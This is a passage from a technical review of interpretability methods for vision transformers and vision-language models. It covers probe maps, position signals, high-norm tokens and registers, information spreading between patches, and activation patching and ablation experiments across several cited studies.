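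The language model receives the image tokens as one long sequence and has to infer where each row ends. Its position signal was clearest near the corners and the ends of rows, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that it uses the corners to locate the row ends. If so, a probe map from the middle of the language model can contain a position signal that was hardly decodable from the tokens when they entered the model.

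Differences in models and tasks could explain the apparent conflict with the strong stripes that Cui and colleagues found just after the connector. LLaVA's CLIP vision transformer is one of the models with little position signal in its final tokens, and predicting one of three places is much easier than predicting one of 24 columns. Low accuracy for exact position therefore doesn't rule out position as the cause of a pattern in a map.

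### Removing position from the tokens

Besides subtracting the mean at each position, researchers can remove the directions that predict location. Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) did this in *Franca* after finding that DINOv2 often groups patches by their position in the image. They sorted patches from COCO photographs into 65,000 clusters of similar tokens, and many clusters contained patches from the same part of the image.

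Their method fits a linear layer that predicts a patch's row and column from its token. From its weights, they compute two perpendicular directions of length one, $u_r$ and $u_c$, and subtract the token's components along them:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u_r)\,u_r - (h \cdot u_c)\,u_c$$

They then fit a new position layer on the result and repeat the process until prediction stops getting worse, usually within nine rounds. It takes several rounds because position is encoded in more than two directions.

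For a linear probe, changing the tokens this way is equivalent to changing the probe, because $w \cdot h' = w' \cdot h$, where $w'$ is $w$ without its components along $u_r$ and $u_c$. Like subtracting position means, this correction can remove real content along with position, and it leaves any non-linear position signal in place.

### Features that correlate with location

Order is an extreme case, because the label is a kind of position. Many ordinary features, such as sky, road, or a face in a portrait, also depend on location. Suppose half of all training patches show sky, including 80% of those in the top half of the photographs and 20% of those in the bottom half. A plain blue patch that is equally likely to be sky or water based on color alone has an 80% chance of being sky in the top half and a 20% chance in the bottom half.

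A probe fitted optimally to these tokens will use this information, adding $\log 4$ (about 1.39) to the score of every patch in the top half and subtracting it in the bottom half. If a patch's pixels alone make water twice as likely as sky, the patch still has a 67% chance of being sky when it lies in the top half, and the probe will label it as sky. On average, this makes the probe more accurate on held-out photographs, because sky is usually at the top there too. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show that part of the map reflects where sky usually is.

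The probe is less likely to rely on position if each location holds the feature equally often in the training images. For a dog, a researcher can do this by pasting the animal into random places. The two shifted layouts only partly achieve this, because four of the five locations still have a single label. The order of objects can't be completely separated from position, because the leftmost of three squares can never lie at the right edge of the image.

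## Measurements of how information spreads between patches

A background token can score high because of its position, which can produce stripes on its own, or because attention has brought in content from the object. The second case is an example of spread, where a token contains information that entered the model at another patch. Content can spread between neighbouring tokens, moving a little further in each layer. Attention can also gather content from the whole image and write it to nearly all tokens, or to only a few.

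### Halos, lifts and isolated bright patches

Each outcome produces a different pattern in a probe map. Suppose a row of seven patches has an object in the fourth, and local mixing in each layer adds a quarter of each neighbour's score to every token's own. The table shows the scores after two such layers. The last two rows show the scores if global attention instead adds the same amount to every token, or writes image-wide content to patch 6 alone.

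| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (object) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers of local mixing | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Image-wide content in every token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image-wide content in one token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Local mixing raises the scores of patches around the object, so a threshold of 1.5 would mark three patches instead of one. Subtracting the mean score removes the uniform increase, as in the earlier four-patch example. An isolated high-scoring patch is more misleading. Patch 6 has the highest score but shows no part of the object, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 would lower the object's score to 0.67.

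None of these signs is conclusive. Patches at an object's edge contain part of the object, so they also look like a halo. If the probe gives the spread content a negative weight, the halo and the isolated patch appear dark.

### Attention distance and classifiers for single tokens

Standard vision transformers can use both routes from the first layer because their lowest layers contain both local and global heads. Raghu and colleagues confirmed this for large models trained on 300 million images, and found only global heads in the highest layers. The same architectures did not develop the local heads when trained only on ImageNet. Models thus need enough data to learn local mixing, and a map from a model trained on less data may have no halo even in early layers.

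The group also used gradients to measure how strongly the central token depends on each part of the image. This dependence changed from local to global around the middle of the network, but the token's own patch continued to stand out. It stood out much less when they measured the output of attention before the layer added the old token back. A token therefore stays tied to its patch in large part because each layer carries over its existing content unchanged.

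Raghu and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each token of ViT-B/32 models, using ten ImageNet photographs per class. They compared a model that classifies from a class token with one that averages the patch tokens. In the higher layers of the averaging model, a classifier trained on one patch token was about as accurate as one trained on all of them pooled. In the class-token model, classifiers trained on single patch tokens performed poorly. The similarity between final tokens and input patches was also less local in the averaging model.

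The loss is a plausible reason for this. When the patch tokens are averaged, the loss rewards each one for containing information about the dog, even a token that shows only lawn. With a class token, the loss doesn't depend on the final patch tokens, and Raghu and colleagues suggest that these tokens do poorly because they remain local.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. In the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, the model's own class head ranked the correct class first for over half of the background tokens. Ten photographs per class may be too few to train a new classifier to detect information that the class head can use. Each token also had its own classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on one token would work on another.

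### High-norm background tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a few tokens in large models have norms (vector lengths) about ten times those of the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had norms above 150, while most others were below 100. These high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Most were on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

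Darcet and colleagues used linear models to test what the tokens contained. They could identify the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and reconstructing a patch's pixels from a high-norm token also gave larger errors. High-norm tokens were better for image classification. When the group trained a classifier on one randomly chosen token per image, its accuracy at identifying car models was 10.8% with ordinary tokens and 85.2% with high-norm ones. They concluded that the vision model reuses tokens from redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

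Later work repeated this comparison on other models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% in each model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) compared a high-norm token with one from the centre of the image. The table shows how accurately classifiers trained on a single token predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

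| Study | Model | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2, giant | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DeiT-III, medium | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Baxevanakis and colleagues | DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
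| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2, large | 85.6% | 73.3% (centre) | 84.5% |

The small DINOv2 model has no real outliers, and its high-norm and ordinary patch tokens do about equally well at classification. OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III have outliers even at modest sizes. The pattern also depends on the architecture. In PVT, which reduces the grid in stages, high-norm tokens were worse for classification than ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%).

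Classification accuracy from ordinary tokens is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the class isn't stored in only a few tokens. However, some of the randomly chosen tokens must lie on the object, so their accuracy could come from what their own patches show or from information that spread from other patches.

Jiang and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens in a 12-layer OpenCLIP model appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were strongly active at exactly those patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero elsewhere. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange the tokens in the shape of a heart. Since such a token can be moved without changing the image, this is strong evidence that a bright spot there needn't mark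 anything relevant in its patch.

Moving high-norm tokens onto a patch also hides what the patch shows. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it, and it did so in 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. Moving the tokens onto the writing reduced the rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%).

None of the classifiers in the table was a transferred probe, so their accuracies don't show how bright these tokens would be on a map made with a probe trained on the class token. Brightness also depends on token length. A token ten times as long can get an extreme score, positive or negative, even when it is only slightly aligned with $w$. Normalising the tokens first removes this effect, but they still carry information about the whole image.

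### Registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which the model can use for storage in place of patch tokens. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. For DINOv2, registers also raised the overlap score of a linear probe for outlining objects on ADE20K from 46.6% to 47.9%, but the score hardly changed for the other two models.

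Jiang and colleagues got much the same result without retraining. They appended a token of zeros to an already trained model and moved the high-norm activations there. On ADE20K, this raised the overlap for DINOv2 from 48.2% to 49.1%, the same as with trained registers. Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high-norm token somewhere, though it doesn't have to be at a particular patch.

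Moving the storage into registers removes the isolated bright patches, but the remaining patch tokens may still carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* tests this by finding the patch token most similar to the class token and recording how often it lies inside the object's bounding box. For a ViT trained on labels, the rate was 42.7% without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, it was 39.8% without and 37.6% with. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm tokens but reached only 45.3%. Comparable convolutional networks scored between 53.9% and 71.1%.

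The paper attributes these results to "lazy aggregation", a shift of the object's content into the background that the image-level loss doesn't penalise. The rate for a ViT-B/16 stayed between 42% and 44% throughout training, so any such shift happens early. In a smaller ViT, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the rate from 50.1% to 59.8% but reduced classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. With windows in only four layers, the rate was 52.1% and accuracy was 71.7%.

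The window experiment is good evidence that long-range attention affects where the best match lies, but weaker evidence that the object's content moved there. The class token may resemble a background token for other reasons, such as scenery typical of the class. The comparison with convolutional networks is also uneven because they have no class token. The paper used the average of the grid vectors instead, and each vector contributes to that average.

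Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global*, tested whether the class token still takes information from the patches once a model has registers. In the last layer of four sizes of DINOv2, they let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers. In the small and base models, the patch-only output had almost the same structure across images as the full output. The match was worse in the large model, and in the giant model the registers reproduced the full output better than the patches did. For one photograph in the giant model, the patches' contribution was practically unrelated to the full attention output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

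Information can also bypass the final patch tokens without registers. In the giant model without registers, the class token was nearly complete before the last layer, and the part carried over from earlier layers dominated its final state. That information must have come from the patches earlier, since nothing else in the input depends on the image. But the final patch tokens no longer had to contain it in a form the class token could use.

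This is a reason for caution when using class-token probes on large models, though it doesn't predict which maps will fail. In the survey by Schaffer and colleagues, the giant DINOv2 model with registers produced clearly aligned maps, even though its last-layer link is the weakest. How the class token gets its content is evidently separate from how a readout ranks the patches.

### Long training and selective attention

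*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) uses the term "semantic diffusion" for image-wide content that spreads through the patch tokens beyond what their own patches justify. This is meant to explain why a model can get better at classification during long training while its patch tokens get worse for outlining objects. The paper treats high-norm tokens as a symptom of diffusion, not its cause.

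Su trained a small DINO model on ImageNet for 200 epochs and recorded, by layer and epoch, how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box. This happened more often in shallow layers than in deep ones throughout training, but linear probes for outlining objects worked much worse on the shallow layers. A token can therefore be local without containing much about the object's class. Adding the class token to each patch token largely made up for the decline in the final layers. This would have helped little if diffusion had already spread everything in the class token to the patch tokens.

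The proposed remedy changes how attention turns comparisons into weights. Su replaced softmax, whose weights are always positive, with entmax-1.5, which can give a weight of exactly zero:

$$A_i = \left[\frac{z_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the result of comparing the query with key $i$, the bracket is zero when its content is negative, and $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. If one patch has $z = 2$ and the other 195 have $z = 0$, softmax gives the matching patch only 3.7% of the weight and spreads the remaining 96.3% over the others. With entmax, $\tau$ is 0, and the matching patch gets all the weight. Any patch can still attend to any other, so a distant patch can still receive weight if it matches the query.

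| Model | ImageNet accuracy | VOC overlap | ADE20K overlap | Cityscapes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.50% | 42.80% | 19.85% | 36.79% |
| Softmax with four registers | 70.03% | 44.34% | 19.52% | 36.00% |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78% | 21.97% | 37.87% |

The gain on VOC is large and came without a loss in classification. Su tested only one model size and did not repeat the training with other random seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise. Better outlines are indirect evidence about how information spreads between patches. A more direct test would remove the object from the image and measure how much a background token's content changes.

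A related design keeps softmax but separates the class token from the patch tokens. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of token at each step of a large DINOv2 model, using 1,000 images. Attention made them much more similar, and the normalisation before the next attention step brought the similarity back to about zero. A map based on similarity to the class token can therefore change considerably depending on whether the researcher takes the tokens before or after this normalisation.

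The group then gave class and patch tokens separate normalisation weights in all 24 layers, and separate query, key and value matrices in the first eight. The average overlap on three outlining tasks rose from 64.5% to 66.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.2%. In another test, they kept the separate normalisation weights and also separated all the other weights in half of the layers. Average overlap was 65.7% when they did this in the first half of the network and 64.5%, the same as the original model, when they did it in the second. The processing that matters for the patch tokens therefore seems to happen in the early layers.

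These gains are for probes trained on patch tokens with outlines. The separate normalisation pushed class and patch tokens further apart, which might make it harder to transfer a probe from one to the other. Marouani and colleagues did not test this.

### Motion direction in video models

Spread is easier to see in video, because a small moving object crosses only a few patches. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. They used 392 synthetic videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions, at one of seven speeds, from varying starting points. The large version of the model has 24 layers and represents each video as 1,568 tokens, a 14 by 14 grid at each of eight time steps.

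The main probes took the average of all these tokens, so they could show when direction became decodable but not where. For that, the group used three further comparisons:

- They fitted linear probes at each spatial position, each with its own weights, to predict the sine and cosine of the direction. Accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly between layers 7 and 8, about a third of the way through the network.
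- They compared these with the averaged tokens, which gave moderate accuracy somewhat earlier, presumably because averaging combines weak signals from many patches.
- They trained probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other half without retraining. Performance on the unseen half also improved sharply at about a third of the depth.

Only the last comparison, across halves of the frame, tested transfer. The probes trained at each position show that many patches contained information about direction, but not whether they encoded it in the same way. The test across halves shows that at least part of the code was shared. Joseph and colleagues don't specify whether the probes in that test took single tokens or an average over the half-frame, so it isn't clear that a probe trained on one patch would work on any other. None of the probes were trained on a class token.

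The position signal can't explain why the separate probes succeed, because each was fitted at a single position, where that signal is the same in every video. In many of the videos, the ball also never passes through a given patch, so a probe that reliably predicts the ball's direction from that patch must rely on information from other patches. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction changes from a local signal into one encoded redundantly across many patches.

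Attention over short distances contributes to this global result. When the group blocked attention between patches up to three apart in the layers around the transition, $R^2$ fell from 0.72 to 0.53 for the separate probes, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for the averaged tokens. Blocking distances up to seven lowered the figures to 0.30 and 0.93, though for a patch near the centre that range covers about three quarters of the grid and is hardly local. Direction could still be decoded from the video as a whole, but less of it reached the individual patches. A uniform lift can thus develop partly through mixing over limited distances, so a map without a halo doesn't rule out local spreading.

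### Layers and training methods that favour a local reading

In the first few layers, attention has mixed in little information from other patches, so a high score there is most likely to reflect the patch's own content. But features such as an object's class or direction of motion are often hard to decode in those layers. In V-JEPA 2, probes could reliably decode direction from single patches only after that information had spread between patches. The layer with the best probe accuracy is therefore a poor default for mapping where a feature is, and researchers should compare it with earlier layers.

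When training gives each patch its own target, it is more plausible that a probe's output at a patch reflects that patch's content. DINOv2 learns partly by predicting the content of hidden patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues could identify the exact position of 28.1% of ordinary tokens in DINOv2's small version, compared with 7.5% in DeiT-III and 6.8% in OpenCLIP, even though DINOv2's much finer grid had more possible positions. Pixel reconstruction also worked better with DINOv2. They credit the hidden-patch objective, but the models also differ in other ways.

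If a model averages its patch tokens to produce its answer, a patch's probe score is less likely to reflect only that patch's content, because the loss rewards class information in any token. Large models trained for a long time without registers may also produce isolated bright patches in the probe map, which a map of token norms can usually reveal. If a model uses a class token and has no patch-level target, knowing the training method alone does little to help interpret the final patch tokens.

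Even tokens rich in local detail can carry information about the whole image. In the small DINOv2 model, which has no real outliers, a classifier given one randomly chosen ordinary token predicted the correct ImageNet class 55.6% of the time.

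## Interventions: does the model use the patches that the map highlights?

A probe map can't show which tokens the model's answer depends on, because it is computed without using that answer. To find out, researchers change some tokens during a run and check whether the answer changes.

### Six swaps between two images

The main method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an image $x$ and on another image $x'$, replaces a set $S$ of tokens in the first run with those from the same layer of the second, and lets the model finish:

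$$\tilde h_i = \begin{cases} h_i(x') & \text{if } i \in S \\ h_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the answer moves towards the one for $x'$, the replaced tokens influence it at that layer. Unlike a probe, which tests whether information is present in a token, a swap tests whether later layers use something in it. The swap doesn't identify what they use, because it replaces everything in the token, including colour and position. Only a careful choice of images can narrow this down.

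Huang and Chang used such pairs with their counting model. In one pair, the first image shows a single black square that fills one patch. The second shows the same square and a black rectangle three patches long. The model answers 1 and 2. They made six kinds of swap, one layer at a time:

| Tokens replaced | Source of the new tokens | Change in the answer | Layers where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
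| Empty patches where the rectangle would be | Two-object image | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Rectangle | One-object image | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square | Two-object image | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square | One-object image | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Two-object image | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Class token | One-object image | 2 to 1 | Final |

The rectangle's results are unsurprising because in early layers its tokens contain mostly their own pixels, so swapping them is almost the same as drawing or erasing the rectangle. The square's results are more revealing because its patch looks the same in both images. Before the first layer, its tokens in the two images are identical and swapping them does nothing. In the middle layers the swap changes the count, so by then the square's token must contain information about the rest of the image, and later layers must use it.

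That information is not an accurate total. In another pair, one image had a rectangle and three squares, and the other had only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's tokens from the four-object run into the single-object run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from zero) and had no effect from layer 9 on. Moving the tokens for the rectangle and two of the squares together never produced the answer 4.

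### When decoding and influence disagree

Combining these swaps with Huang and Chang's linear probes for the total count gives an example of each possible outcome:

| | Swapping changes the answer | Swapping has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Count is decodable | Class token, final layers | Object tokens, final layers; class token, middle layers |
| Count is weakly decodable or not at all | Object tokens, early and middle layers | Class token, early layers |

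A bright patch is easiest to interpret when swapping its token also changes the model's output. Even then, the model may be using something else in the token, because the swap replaces more than the information the probe reads.

If a token is decodable but has no influence on the model's output, the map shows where information has ended up, which may not be where the model gets its answer. For example, the counting model's final-layer object tokens had no influence, although a probe could read the count from them with over 90% accuracy. Background tokens in that layer also contained the count. Patch tokens in the final layer can't affect the class token anyway, but in the four-object example the influence was already gone at layer 9, even though more attention steps followed.

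A dim patch can be just as misleading, because its token may affect the answer even though the probe finds little there. In early layers, each object token contains one part of the count, and no token contains the total yet. A map of the total would correctly be dim, but it would miss the patches that determine the answer. In the middle layers, the count may be hard to decode partly because the probe had too little training data. Huang and Chang fitted it on one token from each of 750 images, which is few for tokens with 768 entries.

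If the probe can't decode the feature from a token and swapping that token doesn't affect the model's output, both results indicate that the token doesn't matter, though only for that layer, probe and pair of images.

A swap that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that changes the answer. The class token contained the count by the middle layers, yet swapping it there had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to it. The patch tokens still came from the original image after the swap, so later layers could restore the original count. The middle-layer class token may therefore contribute to the answer in an ordinary run.

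The study covers one model, one synthetic task and 20 image pairs, and every shape fits the patch grid exactly, unlike objects in photographs. The results show that the patches from which a probe can decode a feature can differ from the patches that influence the model's output, but not how often this happens in other models.

### Data points in scatter plots

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, made similar swaps in LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which are much larger models. The models answered questions about scatter plots of coloured shapes, such as how many points there were, where one lay or how far apart two were. For pairs of plots, they swapped the tokens containing data points, all the other tokens, or the whole layer of the vision transformer.

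At layer 0, swapping the data-point tokens produced the other plot's answer every time, for every task and model. This confirms that the procedure works, but as the group notes, the result is trivial before the first attention step. The two plots differ only in their data points, so swapping those tokens amounts to swapping the images.

In deeper layers, the data-point tokens lost influence relative to the layer as a whole, while the influence of the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. Swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either part. We would expect this if information about the points had spread to the background, because replacing only one part mixes tokens from both plots. In that case, a map that highlighted only the data points in a deep layer would miss tokens that the answer depends on.

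The models also failed to use information that a probe could find. Linear probes read the coordinates of the points from all three vision transformers with 100% accuracy on held-out plots, including plots where the model answered wrongly. When asked to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 got 91% right in the simplest plots and 20% in the most crowded ones. Giving it the correct coordinates improved its answers to most questions.

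However, unlike the probes used for maps, each of these probes received all the tokens of a layer joined into one vector. For LLaMA-3.2, this vector has about two million entries (1,601 tokens with 1,280 entries each). Such a probe can predict the red square's position from which tokens look red and square, even if no single token contains coordinates. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show that a transferred probe would find the coordinates at a particular patch.

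### Swapping squares and stripes

Cui and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether language models use the stripes that their probes for object order had found in the background. Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. A second image shows the same squares in reverse order. In the run on the first image, the group replaced the tokens of the red square on the left with those of the red square on the right of the second image, and replaced the blue square's tokens in the same way.

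Each place in the token sequence keeps its colour, but its tokens now come from the opposite side of an image. A language model would still answer "red" if it located the squares only by their place in the sequence, but "blue" if it relied on position information inside the tokens.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the tokens of the two outer squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the tokens of the squares and their stripes together changed the answer to "blue", directly after the connector and in the language model up to about layer 24 of 28. Each condition used 100 image pairs, and the model had answered both questions of every pair correctly before the swap.

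Another experiment by the group explains why the effect ends there. They swapped the vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. Swapping it at layers up to 19 changed nothing. At layers 20 to 22, the swap transferred the requested square's place in the order, and from layer 23 it transferred the colour. By then the model had already read the relevant information from the image tokens.

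The results were similar for Qwen2-VL-2B, for realistic backgrounds and for scenes made from photographs, but there were exceptions:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the stripes directly after the connector had no effect, although it worked from layer 1 of the language model onwards. A swap at the connector leaves unchanged the features that this model adds directly to the language model's first layers.
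- In Mistral's Pixtral-12B, the swap worked only at layers 8 to 17 of the language model, and only weakly for most columns of objects. The group concludes that Pixtral's language model works out the order largely by itself. Pixtral made more errors on the task, so these results rest on 50 pairs.
- In Gemma-3-4b, the swap at the output of the vision transformer worked for rows but not for columns.

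Cui and colleagues' probes decoded the order in columns almost perfectly from these tokens and also produced stripes in the background. It is therefore more plausible that the order information was present but the language model didn't use it in that form than that the information was missing, which is how Cui and colleagues interpret the Gemma result. If so, Gemma's horizontal stripes are clear in the probe map but have no demonstrated role in the answer.

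The group also tested whether the stripes that matter carry absolute position or relative order. They shifted the squares to one side in one image, and in its partner they shifted them to the other side and reversed their order, so that absolute position and relative order predicted different colours after the swap. The model gave both colours substantial probability, so the swapped tokens carried both kinds of information. But every swapped stripe included a square, and the squares' own tokens contain information about relative order, so the background may have contributed only absolute position.

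### Eight tokens against ninety-six

Another weakness of the comparison between squares and stripes is that the two swaps differ greatly in size. On Qwen2-VL-7B's grid of 12 by 12 tokens, a square covers four tokens, while a full-height stripe four tokens wide covers 48. Swapping two squares therefore replaces 8 of the 144 tokens, while swapping two stripes replaces 96, or two thirds of the image. Cui and colleagues do not report swapping the same number of tokens in another arrangement, or swapping the background without the squares.

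General disruption probably doesn't explain the effect, since the answer changes to one particular colour. But any large group of tokens from the correct side might work as well as a stripe. And when only the squares change, the position information in the other 136 tokens may outweigh that in the squares' tokens. The experiment is good evidence that changing the squares' tokens is not enough to change the answer, and weaker evidence that the relevant information follows the shape of the stripes.

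In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did include a control for size, though they removed information instead of swapping it. They replaced chosen tokens with an average token computed from ImageNet photographs, a method called ablation. The models then had to draw a box around each of two objects in a What'sUp photograph and choose the relation between them from four options. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The target is the object whose location the question asks about, and the reference is the other object.

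| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Accuracy of the target's box | Accuracy of the relation | The same, with as many random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Target | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target and a one-token margin | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 6.5% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Reference and a one-token margin | 10.2% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

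With the target's own tokens replaced, the model could rarely draw the target's box but still named the relation almost as well as before. Extending the replacement by one token in every direction brought the total loss to 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for replacing the same number of random tokens. The number of replaced tokens alone therefore can't explain the loss, and tokens just outside an object seem to matter for spatial relations.

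This supports part of the claim about stripes. However, local mixing would put an object's content in the tokens next to it, and the experiment doesn't test background tokens further away. The model may also have inferred the relation from the remaining object's position in the photograph. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B aren't evidence for or against the claim, because its accuracy on relations was 24.8% before any replacement, about what guessing among four options would give.

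For questions about what an object is, the influential tokens lie mostly on the object and close to it. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced object tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token. Replacing only the tokens on an object, about 13, removed it from a third of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Including a one-token margin around the object, for 33 tokens on average, removed it from 72%. Replacing 40 random tokens, or the 40 that a gradient method ranked as most important, removed the object less often than this. Replacing the high-norm tokens, about three per image, removed it from only 5%.

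Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same contrast in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Replacing an object's tokens reduced the rate at which the model named the object from 58.1% to 19.4%, while replacing equally many random tokens reduced it only to 56.6%. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports that replacing 573 object tokens in a video model lowered accuracy by 92.6%, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it by only 10.7%.

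Models also differ in where they get an object's location. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens at the input to LLaVA's language model, it named objects as well as before, but the accuracy of its bounding boxes fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. LLaVA evidently relies on a token's place in the sequence, whereas Qwen2-VL followed position information inside the tokens in the stripe experiment. When the group copied tokens from an object into the area around it, the predicted box grew. A position signal that a probe finds in the background may therefore matter much more in one model than in another.

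### Information that a model can do without

Swaps and ablations can give different answers for the same tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two approaches in Qwen3-VL-4B. They measured the effect of a swap by how far it raised the probability of $y'$, the answer for the other image:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{swap}}(y') - P_x(y')}{P_{x'}(y') - P_x(y')}$$

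If $y'$ has a probability of 0.1 for the original image, 0.9 for the other one and 0.7 after the swap, then $R$ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

For open questions about what an object was, swapping the image tokens changed the answer at every layer, and swapping the question's tokens never did. The last position was therefore getting information about the object directly from the image tokens. Yet blocking attention from the last position to the image hardly changed accuracy, because the question's tokens had also collected information about the object and the model used them instead.

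Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation shows what a model doesn't need, while a swap shows what it normally uses. So the small loss after Liu and colleagues removed the target's tokens doesn't mean that the model ignores those tokens in an ordinary run.

A patch's influence also depends on the question and the layer. For spatial relations, swapping the image tokens stopped working in the middle of the language model, once the information had moved to the question's tokens. The effect lasted much longer in the stripe experiment. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the question there asks for a colour, which the model can read directly from the image tokens.

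### Adding the probe's direction to every token

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by adding the probes' weight vectors to the image tokens. For each vector $w$ and every image token $i$, the update is

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They tested this on 440 items from COCO photographs, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. An item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly with the two options in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemma-3-4b got 53% right and Qwen2-VL-2B got 60%. The table shows how many of the failures the update corrected, compared with adding random directions.

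| Choice of strength | Gemma: probe | Gemma: random | Qwen: probe | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each item | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| Best fixed strength | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Chosen on other failures | 24.2% | 11.3% | 34.6% | 17.3% |

The top row is an upper limit because it counts a failure as corrected if any tested strength from 1 to 15 worked, and picking that strength requires knowing the right answer. For the bottom row, the group chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest. These figures combine horizontal and vertical questions, and Gemma's come from a slightly smaller set of items. The probe's advantage over random directions shrinks from about fourfold in the top row to about twofold in the bottom row, and the counts are small. On Gemma's horizontal questions, the probe corrected 9 of 41 held-out failures and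 random directions corrected 7.

The update can also make correct answers wrong. Applied at strength 6 to all 440 items, it corrected 22.6% of Gemma's failures but reversed 18.5% of its correct answers, so overall accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Qwen's accuracy rose more, from 60.0% to 70.9%. On seven tests unrelated to spatial relations, this strength lowered accuracy by up to five points. Halving the strength kept every loss within two points and preserved about three quarters of the benefit.

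The improvement in Qwen suggests that the language model is sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't show where the vision transformer encoded the order. Every token receives the same addition, so its effect on a probe map is

$$s_i' = w \cdot (h_i + \alpha w) + b = s_i + \alpha\,(w \cdot w)$$

All the scores rise by the same amount, so the differences between patches don't change. Adding several directions to every token has the same kind of effect. The update therefore contains no information about which object is on the left. It can change the answer only because the language model is non-linear and may process the existing information differently after the shift. The correction could work equally well whether the order is encoded in the object tokens, the background or both.

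Adding a probe's direction can help with a task even when the probe classifies poorly on that task, so the success of the update is a poor measure of what the probe can decode. In Qwen2-VL-2B, Cui and colleagues applied a probe for left and right to objects arranged vertically, treating "left" as "above". It classified 60% of the objects correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding its directions corrected 33.3% of the vertical failures, almost as many as a probe trained on vertical pairs (35.2%). The group suggests that the two axes share a component for "first" and "second".

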